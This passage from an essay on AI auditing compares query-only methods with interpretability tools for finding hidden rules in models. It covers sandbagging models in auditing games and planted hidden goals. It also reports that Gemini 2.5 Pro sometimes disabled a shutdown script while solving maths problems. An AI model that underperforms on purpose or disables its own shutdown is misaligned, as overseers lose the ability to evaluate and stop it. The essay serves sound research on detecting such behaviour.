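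The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models as well. Fine-tuning counts as white-box access, but it doesn't require the auditor to read any weights or activations, and a company could offer it to outsiders through an interface. If fine-tuning exposes a rule that ordinary queries miss, the gap is evidence for letting auditors change the model, but it is little evidence about whether they need to read its weights or activations.

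### Planted rules and learned knowledge

Researchers who plant a rule in a model usually keep it short and build it from inputs that the analyst can list, as Liu and Yang did in their clinical networks. When a model has learned something on its own, the analyst has no such list, and has no particular reason to send the queries that would reveal a relationship they don't suspect.

Tools that read internals might help most when analysts don't yet know what to look for. The Google DeepMind team found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. In one project, researchers found features that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a named person or thing. Changing these features made the model invent facts, or say it didn't know the answer to simple questions. But the team found that once researchers had a clear question, a dataset built for that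 question usually worked better than sparse autoencoders. Comparisons that tell analysts what kind of rule to expect may therefore understate what internals can add.

Learned knowledge could also be harder to read from internals than a planted rule. In 2019, Olah guessed that models' concepts would become clearer until the models reached roughly human ability, then increasingly alien. Tools for inspecting internals would then show concepts that people have no words for.

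If there is no known rule to compare against, researchers can still test an analyst's predictions on new data. They can also change the part of the model that supposedly holds the knowledge and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. The DeepMind team considers artificially constructed models too different from leading ones to be reliable for open-ended research, but still recommends using hidden goals to test whether a method works.

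### Beating the simple method

The same team announced in 2025 that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now judges its work by measurable tasks related to making advanced AI safe, and tries the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they stopped investigating. They no longer think white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

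On this view, a white-box tool should have to beat a good query-only baseline before anyone relies on it. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that requiring a clear route to practical benefits steers people away from important science, noting that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The objection supports funding open-ended research on internals, but an auditor choosing a tool today still needs to know whether it works better than querying the model.

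### Confirming and explaining

Access to internals can help confirm suspected rules even when it doesn't help recover more of them. In the earlier example with one hidden rule per 20 models, only 28% of an analyst's reports were correct. Suppose a white-box test confirms 80% of the correct reports and 10% of the false ones. Then 76% of the confirmed reports would be correct.

This calculation assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes, but in the sandbagging game, the distracting habits made honest models look suspicious in both transcripts and probe results. New queries can also confirm a precise claim. If an analyst reports that a loan model refuses tenants with debts above 40, fifty new applications would be a good test. Internals are more useful when the claim is about why a model did something, because several motives can produce the same answers.

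Access to a model's internals can also help explain its mechanisms. Olah hoped that developers who understood why their models worked could design them deliberately, with much less trial and error. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that opaque models make it hard to judge whether AI systems are sentient and might deserve rights. A query-only baseline for recovering rules doesn't measure any of this, but explanations still need their own tests. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply.

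### Four possible outcomes

Each analyst either recovers a given rule or fails to. The table shows these outcomes for the 160 rules in the invented challenge, with a budget of 100 queries. The white-box analyst can also send queries.

| Query-only analyst | White-box analyst | Number of rules | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers the rule | Recovers the rule | 88 | Recovering the rule does not require internals | Whether the white-box tools contributed anything |
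| Recovers the rule | Fails | 8 | Recovering the rule does not require internals | Whether the tools misled the analyst or the analyst was unlucky |
| Fails | Recovers the rule | 32 | Internals probably made the difference at this budget | Whether more or better queries would have been enough |
| Fails | Fails | 32 | Nothing about whether internals are necessary | Whether anyone could recover the rule with either kind of access |

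When both analysts succeed, the white-box analyst may have ignored the tools and worked from queries, as one team did in Anthropic's auditing game. To find out whether the tools can recover the rule, the organiser would need another run in which the analyst has the tools but can't see the model's answers. If the white-box analyst repeatedly misses rules that queries recover, nobody should use those tools to declare a model free of hidden rules.

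The 32 rules that only the white-box analyst recovered are the evidence that internals help, but how many of them still require internals depends on the query budget. With 1,000 queries, the query-only analyst in the example recovers about 130 rules, up from 96. If it keeps those 96, it gains 34. At most 32 of the new rules can be ones that neither analyst had recovered, so between two and 32 must come from the white-box analyst's 32. That leaves between zero and 30 that queries still can't recover, and the organiser can narrow this range only by publishing the results for each rule. Whether 1,000 queries is acceptable depends on how freely the analyst can run the model.

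When both analysts fail, as they mostly did in the first part of the sandbagging game, it may be more useful to try another method than to add queries or build better tools for studying internals. Fine-tuning the model was more revealing in that game, and access to the training data was more revealing in Anthropic's game.
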